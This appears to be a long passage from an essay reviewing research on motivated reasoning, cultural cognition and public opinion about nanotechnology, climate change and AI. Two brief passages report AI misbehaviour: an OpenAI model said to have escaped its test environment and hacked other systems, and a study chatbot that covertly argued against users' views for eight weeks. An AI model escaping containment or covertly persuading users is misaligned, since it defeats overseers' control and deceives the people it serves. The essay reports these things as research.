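The researchers surveyed about 1,850 American adults online between December 14 and 28, 2006. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, in random order. One described possible benefits, such as food containers that kill bacteria and new treatments for disease. The other described possible risks, such as particles that might harm people who breathe them in and monitoring devices too small to see. Everyone then chose one of four answers, from "the risks will greatly outweigh the benefits" to the reverse. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, so a higher average is more favourable and 2.5 is the midpoint.

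They compared two separate groups because people questioned before and after reading something may change their answers to look open-minded.

| Group | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
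| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |

The information did not change the overall average, but it had opposite effects on people with opposite values. Without it, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, but with it they were 0.24 points less favourable.

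The shifts are small, however. A change of 0.16 is equivalent to 16 in every 100 people moving one step on the scale. The two groups moved apart but did not form opposed camps, since egalitarian communitarians remained just on the favourable side of 2.5 even after reading about the risks.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers used one-tailed tests. Such a test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance. This was defensible because Kahan and colleagues had made their prediction in advance. But the main contrast, between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, had a one-tailed p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. The two-tailed value would be between 0.02 and 0.10, and researchers usually require less than 0.05. The roughly 350 informed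 participants were divided among four types, so each type had only about 90 people if the types were similar in size.

The pattern also fits the theory only in part. Hierarchical communitarians should be torn, since hierarchists tend to dismiss technological risks and communitarians to believe in them. Instead they moved as far toward seeing risk as egalitarian communitarians did. Most of the division was thus between individualists and communitarians, and the contrast between hierarchists and egalitarians met only a looser standard of statistical significance. Democrats and Republicans moved apart by too little to rule out chance. The largest shift was among Black participants, who went from 2.32 to 2.02, though the informed group can have included only a few dozen of them.

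The experiment gives stronger evidence against the idea that familiarity with a technology leads people to support it. Among people who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks and 17% thought the opposite. Among everyone else, the figures were 47% and 40%. (The working paper's text reverses the first pair, but its table gives them in this order.) The better-informed people also worried less about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private guns, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology would not make people worry less about gay marriage, so something else must explain both their lower level of worry and their interest in nanotechnology. Kahan and colleagues found that men, white people, the better educated and individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology.

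This shows that the opinions of the first people to learn about a technology are a poor guide to what others will think once they learn about it too. Knowledge may still have an effect, because two paragraphs can't teach people much.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reported that, in the same survey, 81% of those who read only the definition had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 89% gave an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Reading the two paragraphs raised that share to about 95% without shifting the balance of opinion toward either side. How good or bad nanotechnology made people feel predicted their judgment about twice as well as how much they had heard of it. That finding is of limited value because feeling good about a technology is nearly the same as thinking its benefits outweigh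 its risks.

A scientific journal published the experiment as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). The working paper had called the rival hypothesis "rational enlightenment", and the published version used the more neutral "familiarity hypothesis". According to the working paper's abstract, the results "strongly confirmed" polarization, while the published abstract reported "strong evidence" that cultural cognition would shape attitudes. Neither abstract gave the size of the shifts, which were a fraction of a step.

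One of the researchers, John Gastil, told the Nanotechnology Project that attitudes toward nanotechnology might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change. Nanotechnology has since gone into sunscreens and computer chips without becoming a partisan issue. The experiment may have detected a real tendency, but that tendency isn't enough to cause a public dispute if nobody with a following takes up the issue.

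### The same credentials, two verdicts

Kahan and Rejeski also described an experiment in which participants read arguments about nanotechnology attributed to invented policy experts. People tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. Participants with different values disagreed less when each group could find experts on both sides who seemed to share its values. So a debate between two experts can divide an audience more when each expert seems to belong to a different camp.

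The best-known experiment on this question covered topics on which people already had strong views. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) asked 1,500 American adults to imagine a friend who planned to read a book on a disputed issue. Participants saw the author's photograph, an extract and the author's credentials, which included a doctorate from one leading university and a post at another. The researchers randomly chose whether the extract described the danger as established or the evidence as unsettled. Participants then said whether they agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

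On climate change, whether people accepted the author as an expert depended heavily on his position, even though his credentials stayed the same. When he called the danger established, hierarchical individualists were more than 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarian communitarians were the less likely group, by more than 50 points. Results for nuclear waste disposal and concealed-handgun laws also followed people's values.

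The same values predicted what people thought most scientists believed. Kahan and colleagues argued that the two findings are connected, because people who count only scientists who share their views as experts will remember many experts on their own side and few on the other, and will sincerely conclude that most scientists agree with them. If so, people in both camps think they are already listening to the experts.

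This result also weakens one of the explanations of polarization without bias. Jern and colleagues showed that both sides in the 1979 death penalty experiment could have been reasoning correctly by assuming that each side thought most experts disagreed with it. But on the subjects Kahan and colleagues asked about, people tended to think that scientific opinion leaned their own way.

The gaps are many times larger than any in the nanotechnology experiment, probably because Americans had been hearing about climate change from their own side for years. The two studies used different questions, though, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. Years of prior exposure make the climate result more relevant to real disputes but also harder to interpret, because participants arrived with beliefs about the climate as well as wishes about it.

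### Are clever people more biased?

If people use reasoning to defend what they want to believe, those who reason well should be better at defending it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults with a problem most people get wrong. Participants saw results from an invented skin cream trial. In one version, 223 of the patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse.

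Of the patients who used the cream, 223 out of 298 improved, or 75%. Of those who didn't, 107 out of 128 improved, or 84%, so patients did better without it. Many people notice that 223 is much bigger than 107 and conclude that the cream works, but the right comparison is between proportions, because more people used the cream than went without it.

Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of whether banning concealed handguns in public cut crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for some of them, so the correct answer was sometimes that the ban cut crime and sometimes that it increased crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version in which crime rose in 223 cities with the ban and fell in 75, and rose in 107 cities without it and fell in 21. A hasty reader would conclude that the ban increased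 crime, but crime rose in a smaller proportion of the cities that had it.

On the skin cream problem, people with better numeracy (skill with numbers) were more likely to be right. On the handgun ban problem, accuracy also depended on politics. Among the less numerate, people whose political side the correct answer supported were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose side it contradicted. Among the highly numerate, the gap was 45 points.

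Kahan and colleagues' explanation was that everyone sees the tempting wrong answer first. A numerate person who likes that answer stops there, while one who dislikes it keeps working and finds the mistake. Less numerate people are less able to find the mistake, whether or not they like the answer. The researchers thought that reasoning this way may be sensible for each individual. One voter's opinion of gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but an opinion that the voter's friends reject can end those friendships.

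The finding is alarming because it implies that better education in statistics could deepen disputes about policy. It was also uncertain from the start, because the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of about 16 points. The true difference could have been anywhere from about 4 to 36 points.

Later results are mixed. Nurse and Grant (2019), in *I’ll See It When I Believe It*, found a similar pattern among Australian adults who read data about climate change. Persson and colleagues, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), did not find it. They published their analysis plan beforehand, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most interesting result, and their study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effect.

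Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran the most demanding test, using five contentious issues and a large random sample of Americans. People at all levels of numeracy read the table more accurately when the right answer agreed with their side. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited their politics, and numeracy did not widen the gap between the two cases.

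Research on climate change suggests something similar. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024), participants evaluated two invented studies with different outcomes, and their judgments tended to favour their existing attitudes. More numerate participants treated the two studies more evenly. The researchers could not tell whether numeracy also weakened the influence of people's attitudes, because the statistical evidence did not clearly favour either answer.

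The claim that clever people are more biased has therefore held up badly, but the more modest claim that people read data more accurately when it suits their views is well supported. The results also partly support the deficit model, because statistical skill helped people get the right answer even when they disliked it. It did not bring the two sides into agreement, however.

### Telling a wish from a belief

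People can favour evidence that suits their side without being motivated to reach a particular conclusion. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that the usual experiments can't rule this out. Researchers randomly assign people to see a result that suits the left or the right, then attribute any difference in how the two sides respond to political motives. Random assignment makes the groups who see each result alike, but Democrats and Republicans still differ in what they already believe and whom they already trust, and a sensible person uses both when judging new evidence.

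Kahan's experiment with the credentials shows how far this could go. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that climate change is not an established danger, and thinks there is an 80% chance that an author with such impressive credentials is a real expert. Suppose also that real experts reach the right conclusion 90% of the time and pretenders 50% of the time. If the author calls the danger established, the reader should lower the chance that he is an expert from 80% to 59%. If he calls the evidence unsettled, the reader should raise it to 87%. For a reader who is 90% sure of the danger, the two results are swapped.

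These two readers end up 28 points apart in how sure they are that each author is an expert, though both want only the truth. Their answers could differ much more. If everyone calls an author an expert only when at least 70% sure, one reader will always say yes where the other says no. So the huge gaps on climate change don't by themselves prove motivated reasoning. The calculation doesn't rule it out either, because nobody asked the participants how sure they were beforehand.

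The nanotechnology experiment seems less open to this objection. Its groups started with similar views, and most participants had never thought about the subject. But they did have beliefs about similar things. Someone who remembers companies insisting that asbestos was safe has a reason to pay more attention to a paragraph about particles that might be harmful to breathe, and may well be an egalitarian communitarian.

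The simplest remedy is to measure people's beliefs first and allow for them in the analysis. Stagnaro and colleagues did this, and people were still more accurate about congenial results. This supports the motivated reasoning explanation, but a few survey questions can't capture everything a person believes about gun control or immigration, and the effect of the beliefs they miss can be mistaken for motivated reasoning.

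Another approach is to calculate what an unbiased person should conclude and compare people's answers with that. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans how likely various politically charged claims were to be true, gave them imperfect but informative signals about the answers, and asked again. Participants who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the belief that Bayes' rule required. The researchers found little sign that analytic thinking increased political bias, which agrees with the failed replications of motivated numeracy. The method tests whether people depart from Bayes' rule, but it can't always show why.

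The economist Michael Thaler found a better way to remove the influence of earlier beliefs. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), participants estimated figures such as a crime rate, choosing a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their answer. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants had to judge which.

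By their own account the message tells them nothing about the source. If M is the number a participant gave,

P("higher" | honest source) = P(truth is above M) = 1/2, and

P("higher" | lying source) = P(truth is below M) = 1/2.

The same is true of "lower". A person without a directional goal should therefore trust both messages equally, whatever their politics and earlier beliefs. Thaler's participants were instead more inclined to believe messages that favoured their party's position, on subjects that included climate change, immigration, crime and gun laws. Another explanation would require people to have misstated their own halfway point in a direction that matched their politics. That is possible, since few people are used to thinking in terms of a halfway point, but a preference for good news for their side is a more natural explanation.

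An even better design would assign the motive itself at random, as the researchers did when they led students to value extraversion or introversion. Kunda also described a substitute for random assignment. Men and women read an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Among the women, heavy coffee drinkers found it less convincing than light drinkers did. Among the men, heavy and light drinkers found it equally convincing. Heavy drinkers were more sceptical than light drinkers only when the claim threatened them, which is hard to explain by what they already believed about coffee.

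Researchers can't randomly assign people to a political party, but they can pay them for correct answers, which gives them a reason to set politics aside. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues found that small payments sharply reduced the differences between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. The payments may have made people think harder, but many participants probably knew the less welcome answer already and, without payment, would have given the one that favored their party. If so, some of the factual disagreement that pollsters record comes from people giving answers they don't believe, not from motivated reasoning.

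Together, these designs make it likely that political motives bias how people judge evidence, but that earlier experiments exaggerated the bias because their results also included the effects of belief and trust. The distinction matters in practice because people who reject a warning based on what they already believe should eventually change their minds if they get enough good evidence from sources they trust. More evidence will do less for people who reject the warning because accepting it would hurt, and it may help more to change the consequences of accepting it. In the climate experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the scientists' view on average as the consensus grew, which is hard to reconcile with a motive strong enough to block evidence altogether.

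Even a perfect experiment that controls for people's earlier beliefs would leave open whether motivated reasoning shaped those beliefs. People may have acquired them through years of choosing newspapers and friends they agreed with. A woman may reasonably reject a new study because it contradicts everything she has read, but motivated reasoning may have influenced what she chose to read.

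## Experiments on how people judge AI

People have been arguing about AI for much less time than about climate change or gun control, and most formed their first opinion of a chatbot after 2022. They may still like or dislike AI, distrust the companies that sell it, or object to particular uses of it on political grounds. Several teams have tested whether such attitudes affect how people take in information about AI. The results help explain disagreement only if it is clear whether they come from a motive, a prior belief or ordinary learning, and whether the information brought people's views closer together or moved them further apart.

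### Misreading a table

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) applies Kahan's table problem, in which a hasty reader compares totals instead of proportions, to AI. German adults saw the results of an invented survey of people who had applied for parking permits. In one version, human clerks had left 348 applicants satisfied and 98 dissatisfied, while an AI system had left 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied. The clerks satisfied more applicants, but the AI satisfied a larger share of its applicants (83%) than the clerks did (78%). In another version the figures were swapped, so the clerks did better. A control group saw the same figures for "Municipality A" and "Municipality B" and had no reason to prefer either.

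The parking experiment had 1,692 participants. Another 2,464 judged similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and about predictions of which prisoners would commit another crime. All of them first filled in a standard questionnaire on attitudes to AI, with statements such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous."

Many people got the tables wrong. The share who chose the right answer was 52% on parking permits, about the same as chance, 66% on cars and 61% on prisoners. Errors also tended to fit people's attitudes to AI. On parking permits, people whose attitude fully matched the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than the control group, and people whose attitude fully contradicted it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for cars were similar. On prisoners, people missed unwelcome answers more often than the control group but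 did no better on welcome ones. These estimates are for people at the two ends of the attitude scale, so the effect on someone with mild views would be smaller.

Wanting stricter AI regulation made little difference, except on the prisoners table, where people who wanted it did up to 15 points worse when the answer was unwelcome. Hemesath and Tepe took this as a sign that feelings about AI bias people more than political views do. But they measured feelings with a long questionnaire and the political view with one statement, because the statements they had written about regulation did not fit together well. A single statement measures a view less precisely, which tends to make the view's effects look smaller.

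Like many of the political experiments, this one can't separate what people want from what they expect. The questionnaire covers both emotions and beliefs about AI, including whether it makes errors, but Hemesath and Tepe did not ask participants what they expected the tables to show. Someone who thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes may accept the clerks' bigger number without checking, even if she would be glad to be wrong. Hemesath and Tepe suggest a further test that varies who produced the data, for example an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank.

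The experiments also measured how people read a table, not whether their opinion of AI changed afterwards, so the two sides may not have moved apart. In practice, a city could publish an honest evaluation of its new AI system, and an enthusiast and a sceptic could come away with opposite ideas of what it found.

### Verdicts that suit one's politics

People may like AI in general and still reject a particular conclusion it reaches. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, described an AI system that looks for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and loan managers. Some of its findings would suit liberals, such as a loan manager rejecting an unusual number of same-sex couples. Others would suit conservatives, such as a judge ruling against companies unusually often in pollution cases. Participants rated from 1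 to 5 whether the judge or manager should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgment and whether the AI was being fair.

Liu and Moore measured effects in standard deviations, a unit for how widely answers are spread. In many surveys, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. In their first experiment, with 201 people, a participant who was one standard deviation more conservative than another was 0.16 standard deviations less willing to investigate when the finding suited liberals, and 0.15 more willing when it suited conservatives. Each difference is about 0.15 points on the five-point scale. Trust in the AI and perceived fairness followed the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance. In a second experiment, with 301 people, whether the verdict matched participants' politics affected all three ratings. A third, with 302 people, measured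 feelings about LGBTQ+ rights and the environment directly. Participants again judged AI verdicts more favourably when the verdicts matched their views, whatever they thought of AI in general.

The researchers predicted that conservatives would be more affected than liberals, but found the reverse in the first two experiments. This is weak evidence about either group, since roughly three times as many participants were left of centre as right.

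These effects are small, and the most consistent of them may have little to do with AI. A person can accept that the system counted correctly and still think that a judge who often rules against polluters has done nothing wrong. That disagreement is about values, and it would probably also have arisen if a human auditor had found the same pattern, which the experiments did not test. Prior beliefs could also contribute, because someone who thinks banks often discriminate against gay couples has a reason to find the AI's alarm credible.

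People's beliefs about an AI system's politics also affect how well it persuades them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive about policy to Americans who had seen a message suggesting it was biased against their party. Among people who saw no such message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to suspect bias against their own side. The message raised suspicion in both parties, and the difference between them was then too small to distinguish from chance. The loss of persuasive power did not differ reliably by party either. The models of trust described earlier predict this reaction without assuming motivated reasoning, because a Democrat who has just read that ChatGPT favours Republicans has a reason to discount its arguments.

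### News with and without AI

Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* summarises an experiment that seems to show that people distrust anything with AI in it. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) report it in full in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. In March and April 2024, 1,491 members of a representative American panel read three short news excerpts on language, medicine and dating. About half read about AI: OpenAI's GPT models, a program that detects cervical cancer in images, and chatbots that people use as romantic partners. The others read about science without AI: how babies learn language through rhythm, a possible treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each excerpt, participants rated how far they trusted the "innovation/advance".

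Readers of the AI excerpts gave lower ratings in all three fields, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. The dating gap is very large for a survey experiment.

However, the excerpts differed in more than whether they were about AI. Trusting a chatbot means relying on it, and most people want stronger grounds for relying on a product than for believing a harmless finding about babies. The gap was smallest in medicine, the only field where both excerpts described a new medical tool. Some of the distrust in the other two fields may therefore be distrust of products, or of romantic chatbots in particular. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether reading about AI made anyone trust it less than before.

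This study gives better evidence on whether distrust comes from ignorance. The gap in trust was about the same for people who said they followed AI closely and people who said they didn't. Participants also rated how well they understood each development, and differences in these ratings accounted for no more than about a tenth of the gap in any field. Fear, excitement and perceived benefit to humanity accounted for much more. Together with understanding, they explained 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in language. But participants rated all of these at the same time as trust, and a person who distrusts an invention is unlikely to call it a benefit to humanity, so these reactions may be a result of distrust as much as a cause.

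In an analysis done after the main results were in, Nikolova and Angrisani found that men trusted the medical AI almost as much as the ovarian cancer treatment, while women trusted it about 0.35 standard deviations less. Brookings suggests that women may be wary because AI can reinforce existing biases against them. If so, their distrust would be a prior belief with some basis, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

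### Extinction and present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not tone.

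The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms mostly did not fall, which suggests the headlines did not distract people from them. Belief that AI could cause present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

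In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, consistent with no effect. So the evidence is against a large distraction effect on individuals, though it can't rule out a small one.

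A rating scale is also a limited test of the critics' argument, because people can become more worried about everything at once, whereas parliaments and research funders have fixed amounts of time and money. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the finding leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention.

With or without the headlines, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. These ratings are hard to take literally, and people may not separate how bad something would be from how likely it is. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children did best, while messages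 about extinction did worst in every demographic group. This fits the poll in The Argument, in which many voters called extinction likely but few made it a priority.

People may respond differently to arguments for a danger than to headlines that only assert it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an attempt to find out which arguments for AI risk people find compelling. The changes in participants' estimates of the danger were hard to distinguish from random noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling, then lowered their estimate of the chance of disaster from 26% to 0%. People who have never put a number on human extinction may make up a new one each time a researcher asks, in which case a change in the number is poor evidence that they changed their minds.

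A longer explanation had a clearer effect on a more interested audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk among 89 people rose by 6 percentage points after they attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. None of the ten people most familiar with the subject raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, people's estimates were similar however familiar they were with the subject, but afterwards those who had known less about it tended to give higher ones.

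This looks like ordinary learning, since people who already know an argument have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. It also means that the same talk created a small disagreement between beginners and experts. But the audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Some may have raised their estimates only because the survey followed a talk about danger.

### Optimists and pessimists read the same speech

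In the nanotechnology experiment, people with opposite values moved slightly apart after reading two balanced paragraphs. The closest equivalent for AI is much larger and has a different result. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants first wrote how they thought AI and automation were changing jobs. About 37% were pessimistic, 11% were optimistic and 23% were in between, while most of the rest didn't know.

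Some of them then read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. The optimistic version promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. A control group read no statement. The table shows the effect of each statement relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to act | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
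|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The statements mostly changed the minds of people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic one reduced demand for political action only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. Participants could also choose between an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced petition on Change.org. Among those willing to sign one, the balanced statement raised the share choosing the balanced petition by 6 percentage points. Neither political ideology nor knowledge of AI made a significant difference to any of these results.

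These people did not resist a speech they disliked, although motivated reasoning predicts that they would. Their views converged, as Ann's and her friend's did after a warning from a source both trusted. This was partly because people who already mentioned job losses couldn't start mentioning them after a gloomy speech. But views became more polarized among people over 65, people with negative feelings about technology and people whose jobs AI is most likely to affect. Researchers who compare many subgroups will find some exceptions by chance, but the last two groups have the strongest reasons to care about AI's effects.

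People can also disagree about AI because they have received different information. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a short text describing AI as a way to save energy, a short text describing it as a heavy user of energy, or no text. They then asked whether AI would be bad or good for the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5, close to neutral. The favourable text raised the average by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4, leaving the two groups about 50 points apart.

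People in this experiment could come to disagree without being biased. Few seem to have had a firm view of AI's effect on the environment, and most accepted the first one they were given. Some may only have repeated what they had just read, and participants' views on policy moved much less. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies rose by 5.4 points after the unfavourable text and fell by 4.2 after the favourable one, though the fall was within the range of chance. Readers of either text also rated themselves as less informed about the subject than the control group rated itself, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, apparently because they had learned enough to see how much they didn't know.

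### Who delivers the message

Brodeur and colleagues found that a text about AI changed people's opinions by almost the same amount whether it was attributed to a scientist or a journalist. The source should matter if people disagree about AI because they trust different experts. The favourable text raised opinions by 20.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 20.7 when attributed to a journalist. Of the many outcomes measured, the source affected only how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI. The unfavourable text lowered opinions by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientist and 30.4 when attributed to a journalist.

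This is weaker evidence against the trust explanation than it looks, because the journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the same kind of expert. Neither messenger seemed to belong to a political camp, whereas in the experiments by Kahan and his colleagues, people disagreed about experts whose values they could guess.

The heads of AI companies are more divisive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about the dangers of AI. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

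In the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a story about an OpenAI model that had escaped from its closed test environment and hacked other systems, including that of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives as well as liberals now found catastrophic risks plausible.

If conservatives had dismissed the first warning because they didn't want AI to be dangerous, they should have resisted the story too. Their reaction makes more sense if they had doubted the speakers. In Goldman's terms, the company heads were asking people to accept an esoteric claim on their authority, while a novice could understand the break-in. But these were focus groups, not a randomised experiment, and Engagious reported no figures for the change. The second script also differed in other ways, admitting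 that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with a stronger one, that it is dehumanizing.

In both parts of the research, participants disagreed less about policies than about the danger. Those in the first round supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy.

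### A few minutes of reading

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after participants read a single text. Only Battiston and colleagues followed up later, questioning 2,991 of their participants again about two months after the first survey. The groups that had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to act or in which policies they preferred. The second sample was much smaller, so an effect of a point or two could have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a newspaper article can permanently change the public's view of AI.

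Participants also read more carefully than most people do. Battiston and colleagues didn't let them continue until they had answered questions about the speech correctly, and four in ten made at least one mistake. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion about economic policy, not AI, on American registered voters who used a chatbot as they normally would. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view whenever the policy came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Survey experiments are much more like the single conversation than the eight weeks of ordinary use.

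Invented material is another source of exaggeration. Researchers study party cues by telling people which party supports a policy and seeing whether they follow it. Earlier experiments with artificial texts often found strong effects, but Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in real news barely changed most people's views. Real articles give readers more to think about than the name of a party. Invented material can also provoke too little reaction. The table about parking permits gave people little reason to care, and Engagious got a stronger reaction from a real break-in than from predictions.

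Outside an experiment, people also hear the other side. Brodeur and colleagues gave each person only one text, which is why the groups' views ended up so far apart. Someone who read both would presumably have ended up in between. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement had a smaller effect on demand for political action than the pessimistic one, as expected if opposing arguments partly cancel out. Years of messages from one side could instead reinforce each other, as they probably did on climate change.

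People also choose much of what they hear, as the Harvard audience did, and random assignment removes that choice. It lets researchers estimate how a message affects the average person assigned to read it, but not who would have read it anyway. None of these experiments attributed a message about AI to a real party leader. Battiston and colleagues invented their politician so that nobody would mistake the speech for a real one, and their participants therefore judged it without knowing whether their own side agreed.

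## Surveys of whether knowledge and use bring agreement

Researchers can't make people experts or give them a year's experience with a chatbot through a few minutes of reading, so to learn how knowledge and experience affect opinion, they survey people who already differ in them. These surveys cover whole populations, but they can't easily separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of whatever led people to acquire it, such as schooling, curiosity or an office job. People who know a lot about a technology could also like it more on average than others do and still disagree more with one another.

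### Science literacy, climate change and nuclear power

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested the deficit model on 1,540 American adults in January 2010. Participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10, answered eight basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved 14 numerical problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat cost a dollar more than the ball. Only 12% worked out that the ball cost five cents.

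People who scored higher on understanding of science worried very slightly less about climate change. They would have worried more if people dismissed it for lack of that understanding. Values made a far larger difference, with hierarchical individualists rating the risk at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4.

People with higher scores were slightly more worried if they were egalitarian communitarians and slightly less worried if they were hierarchical individualists, so the two groups were furthest apart among the people who scored highest. The gap widened only a little, and most of it was already present among low scorers. The estimates imply that people with strongly opposed values differed by about 4.7 points if they had low scores and 5.6 points if they had high ones. Allowing for this widening raised the share of the variation in concern that the researchers could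 explain from 30% to 31%.

Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians both worried less about nuclear power the higher they scored. The estimated difference between low and high scorers was about 2.2 points among hierarchical individualists and 1.1 among egalitarian communitarians, so the gap between the two groups grew from about 1.5 points among low scorers to 2.6 among high scorers. People can therefore learn the same thing and move in the same direction but disagree more, because one side moves further.

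Kahan and colleagues suggested, as a provisional interpretation, that people use their knowledge to defend the view their friends hold, and they asked for experiments. The skin cream and handgun problem was such an experiment, but the strongest later tests did not confirm that numerate people are more biased. The survey result therefore needs another explanation, or at least an additional one. People who know a lot about science may also follow the news more closely, and so know better which opinion belongs to their side.

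### Where education divides people and where it doesn't

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six issues in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They measured education by highest qualification, science courses taken and a science quiz.

| Issue | Did liberals and conservatives differ? | Was the gap wider among the more educated? |
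|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes, on all three measures |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes, on all three measures |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Yes, on two measures |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes, on two measures |
| Nanotechnology | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | No | No |

More education went with wider gaps only where a political gap already existed. Religious people were more sceptical of nanotechnology than others, but education did not widen that difference. The evidence on climate change is weaker than the rest because the main analysis included only 141 people.

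For nanotechnology and climate change, the survey also tested knowledge of the subject itself, and greater knowledge was not associated with wider gaps. This counts somewhat against the idea that people use facts to defend their side, since facts about the climate should be more useful for that than a chemistry course. It fits better with the idea that people learn through education where their side stands. But the climate analysis included so few people that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

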